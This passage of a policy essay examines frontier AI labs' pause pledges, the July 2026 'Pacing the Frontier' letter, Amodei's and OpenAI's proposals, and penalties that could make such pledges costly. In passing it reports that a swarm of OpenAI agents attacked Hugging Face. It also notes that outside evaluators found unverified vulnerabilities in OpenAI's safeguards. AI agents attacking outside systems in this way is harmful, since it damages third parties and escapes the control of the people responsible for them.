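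In July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, who had defended the end of Anthropic's pause pledge in February. The signatories said that society might need the option to buy time as labs automate AI research, and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a deliberate pace.

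The letter goes only a little way towards repair. Its signatories are candid about the danger, but they describe competition as a pressure on the companies without saying that the companies also create it. The letter commits no lab to anything, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that it leaves the mechanisms for pacing undefined. But employees can't commit their employers, and junior researchers owe much less than the executives who chose the launch dates. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

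In his September essay, Amodei, who could commit his company, proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to its employees', companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did. Evaluators who can see how a lab trains its models could also check its reasons for not pausing, so this promise is the part of the essay that best makes amends for feeding the race, even though the labs have not yet given evaluators full access.

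The essay is weaker on candour. Amodei condemned a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", but the two reasons he gave for slowing down were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither reason concerns Anthropic's part in the race. He came closer in November, when he admitted that being ahead speeds up the field, but he did not name a launch that he would now delay.

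People disagree about whether Anthropic has sacrificed much by helping. In November it moved more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Amodei also asked Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and to create a power to block dangerous training. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small companies can't. Karpf objects to letting an industry regulate itself when the company proposing the pace is winning. Amodei's wording gives both critics some support, since he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

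That objection applies better to some of the proposals than to others. An agreement that froze every lab in its current position would suit the leader, but a mandatory wait would set back any lab that relies heavily on its own models for research, as Anthropic does. Amodei also opposed weakening liability law, and wrote that responsibility for harm should be "apportioned based on fault". This is close to the principle behind a duty of repair, though he applied it to the harm AI systems cause and not to a lab's share in starting a race.

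OpenAI's November statement gives outsiders less to enforce. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. UA.News points out that the statement does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did give something up by publishing a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress, but Pachocki has conceded that labs calculate this measure differently.

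### Would this make pledges cheap?

If a lab may break a pledge to pause whenever it judges that pausing would do harm, the pledge seems to bind the lab only when it would have paused anyway. Announcing pledges would still help labs attract staff and reassure governments. Labs could even justify breaking their pledges by racing harder, because a fiercer race would make pausing alone look more dangerous.

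Tech Trenches makes a version of this complaint about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that OpenAI's pause had a similar weakness. In a pilot review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

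A partial reply is that making the pledge absolute would not help. A lab that sincerely believed a pause would endanger the public would break an absolute pledge too, and would have less reason to be open about it. A penalty for breaking the pledge would be more useful. Suppose a lab promises in advance that, for every month it trains a model without a safeguard it pledged, it will give a fifth of its computing power to safety research that its rivals can use. It also promises that an outside reviewer will publish an opinion on whether a pause would have done harm. A lab that believes a pause would hand control of a dangerous technology to a reckless rival should be willing to accept the penalty, while a lab that would only lose a few customers may prefer to pause.

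The price also has to rise with the lab's contribution to the race. Otherwise, the lab could still benefit from making it more dangerous to pause alone. Someone other than the lab would have to assess that contribution and make sure the lab paid. As of early December 2026, no lab had promised to pay such a price, and nobody could have collected it. The complaint is therefore largely right about the pledges labs have made so far.
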